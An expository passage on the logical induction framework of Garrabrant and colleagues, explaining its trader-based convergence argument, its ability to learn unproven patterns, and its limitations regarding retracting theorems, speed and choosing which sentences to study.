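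"Logical Induction" gives the example of a trader who compares the price of a sentence φ with that of "not not φ". Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 55 cents. The trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. The shares cancel out whether φ is true or false, so the trader gains 2.25 cents without knowing what φ is about. If the price difference never shrank, the trader could repeat this every day and make unlimited profits. In a logical inductor, the two prices must therefore converge. Gaifman's axioms allow equivalent sentences to have different probabilities for as long as the proof of their equivalence stays outside the set, whereas logical induction allows this only temporarily.

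Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce such probabilities. The probability of each sentence converges to a fixed value, and these final values obey the ordinary laws of probability. Long before that, the program learns patterns that it can't yet prove. For instance, if there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 0.1.

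The program receives a growing list of theorems, such as "sentence 8517 is false", but not the inferences that led to them. Mira, who inferred that 91 is not prime, and Tom, who read it in a book, could therefore have exactly the same beliefs in this framework. The list of theorems also never shrinks, so the framework has no procedure for withdrawing a theorem and whatever depended on it. Because any sentence missing from a day's list has probability 0, the list doesn't distinguish a statement the reasoner hasn't considered from one it has refuted.

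Logical induction is also far too slow to use, and no general method can calculate how long the program will take to become confident of a theorem. Such a method would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while also checking whether the sentence's probability was still too low after the calculated time, which would show that it had no proof. Church and Turing's results rule out any such test.

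The program also doesn't select which sentences to work on, and a person interested in Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to related ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program that does make this selection could use a logical inductor to find out which facts are likely to be relevant. An agent with a knowledge graph could likewise use one to estimate which of the statements it has only considered are worth trying to prove.
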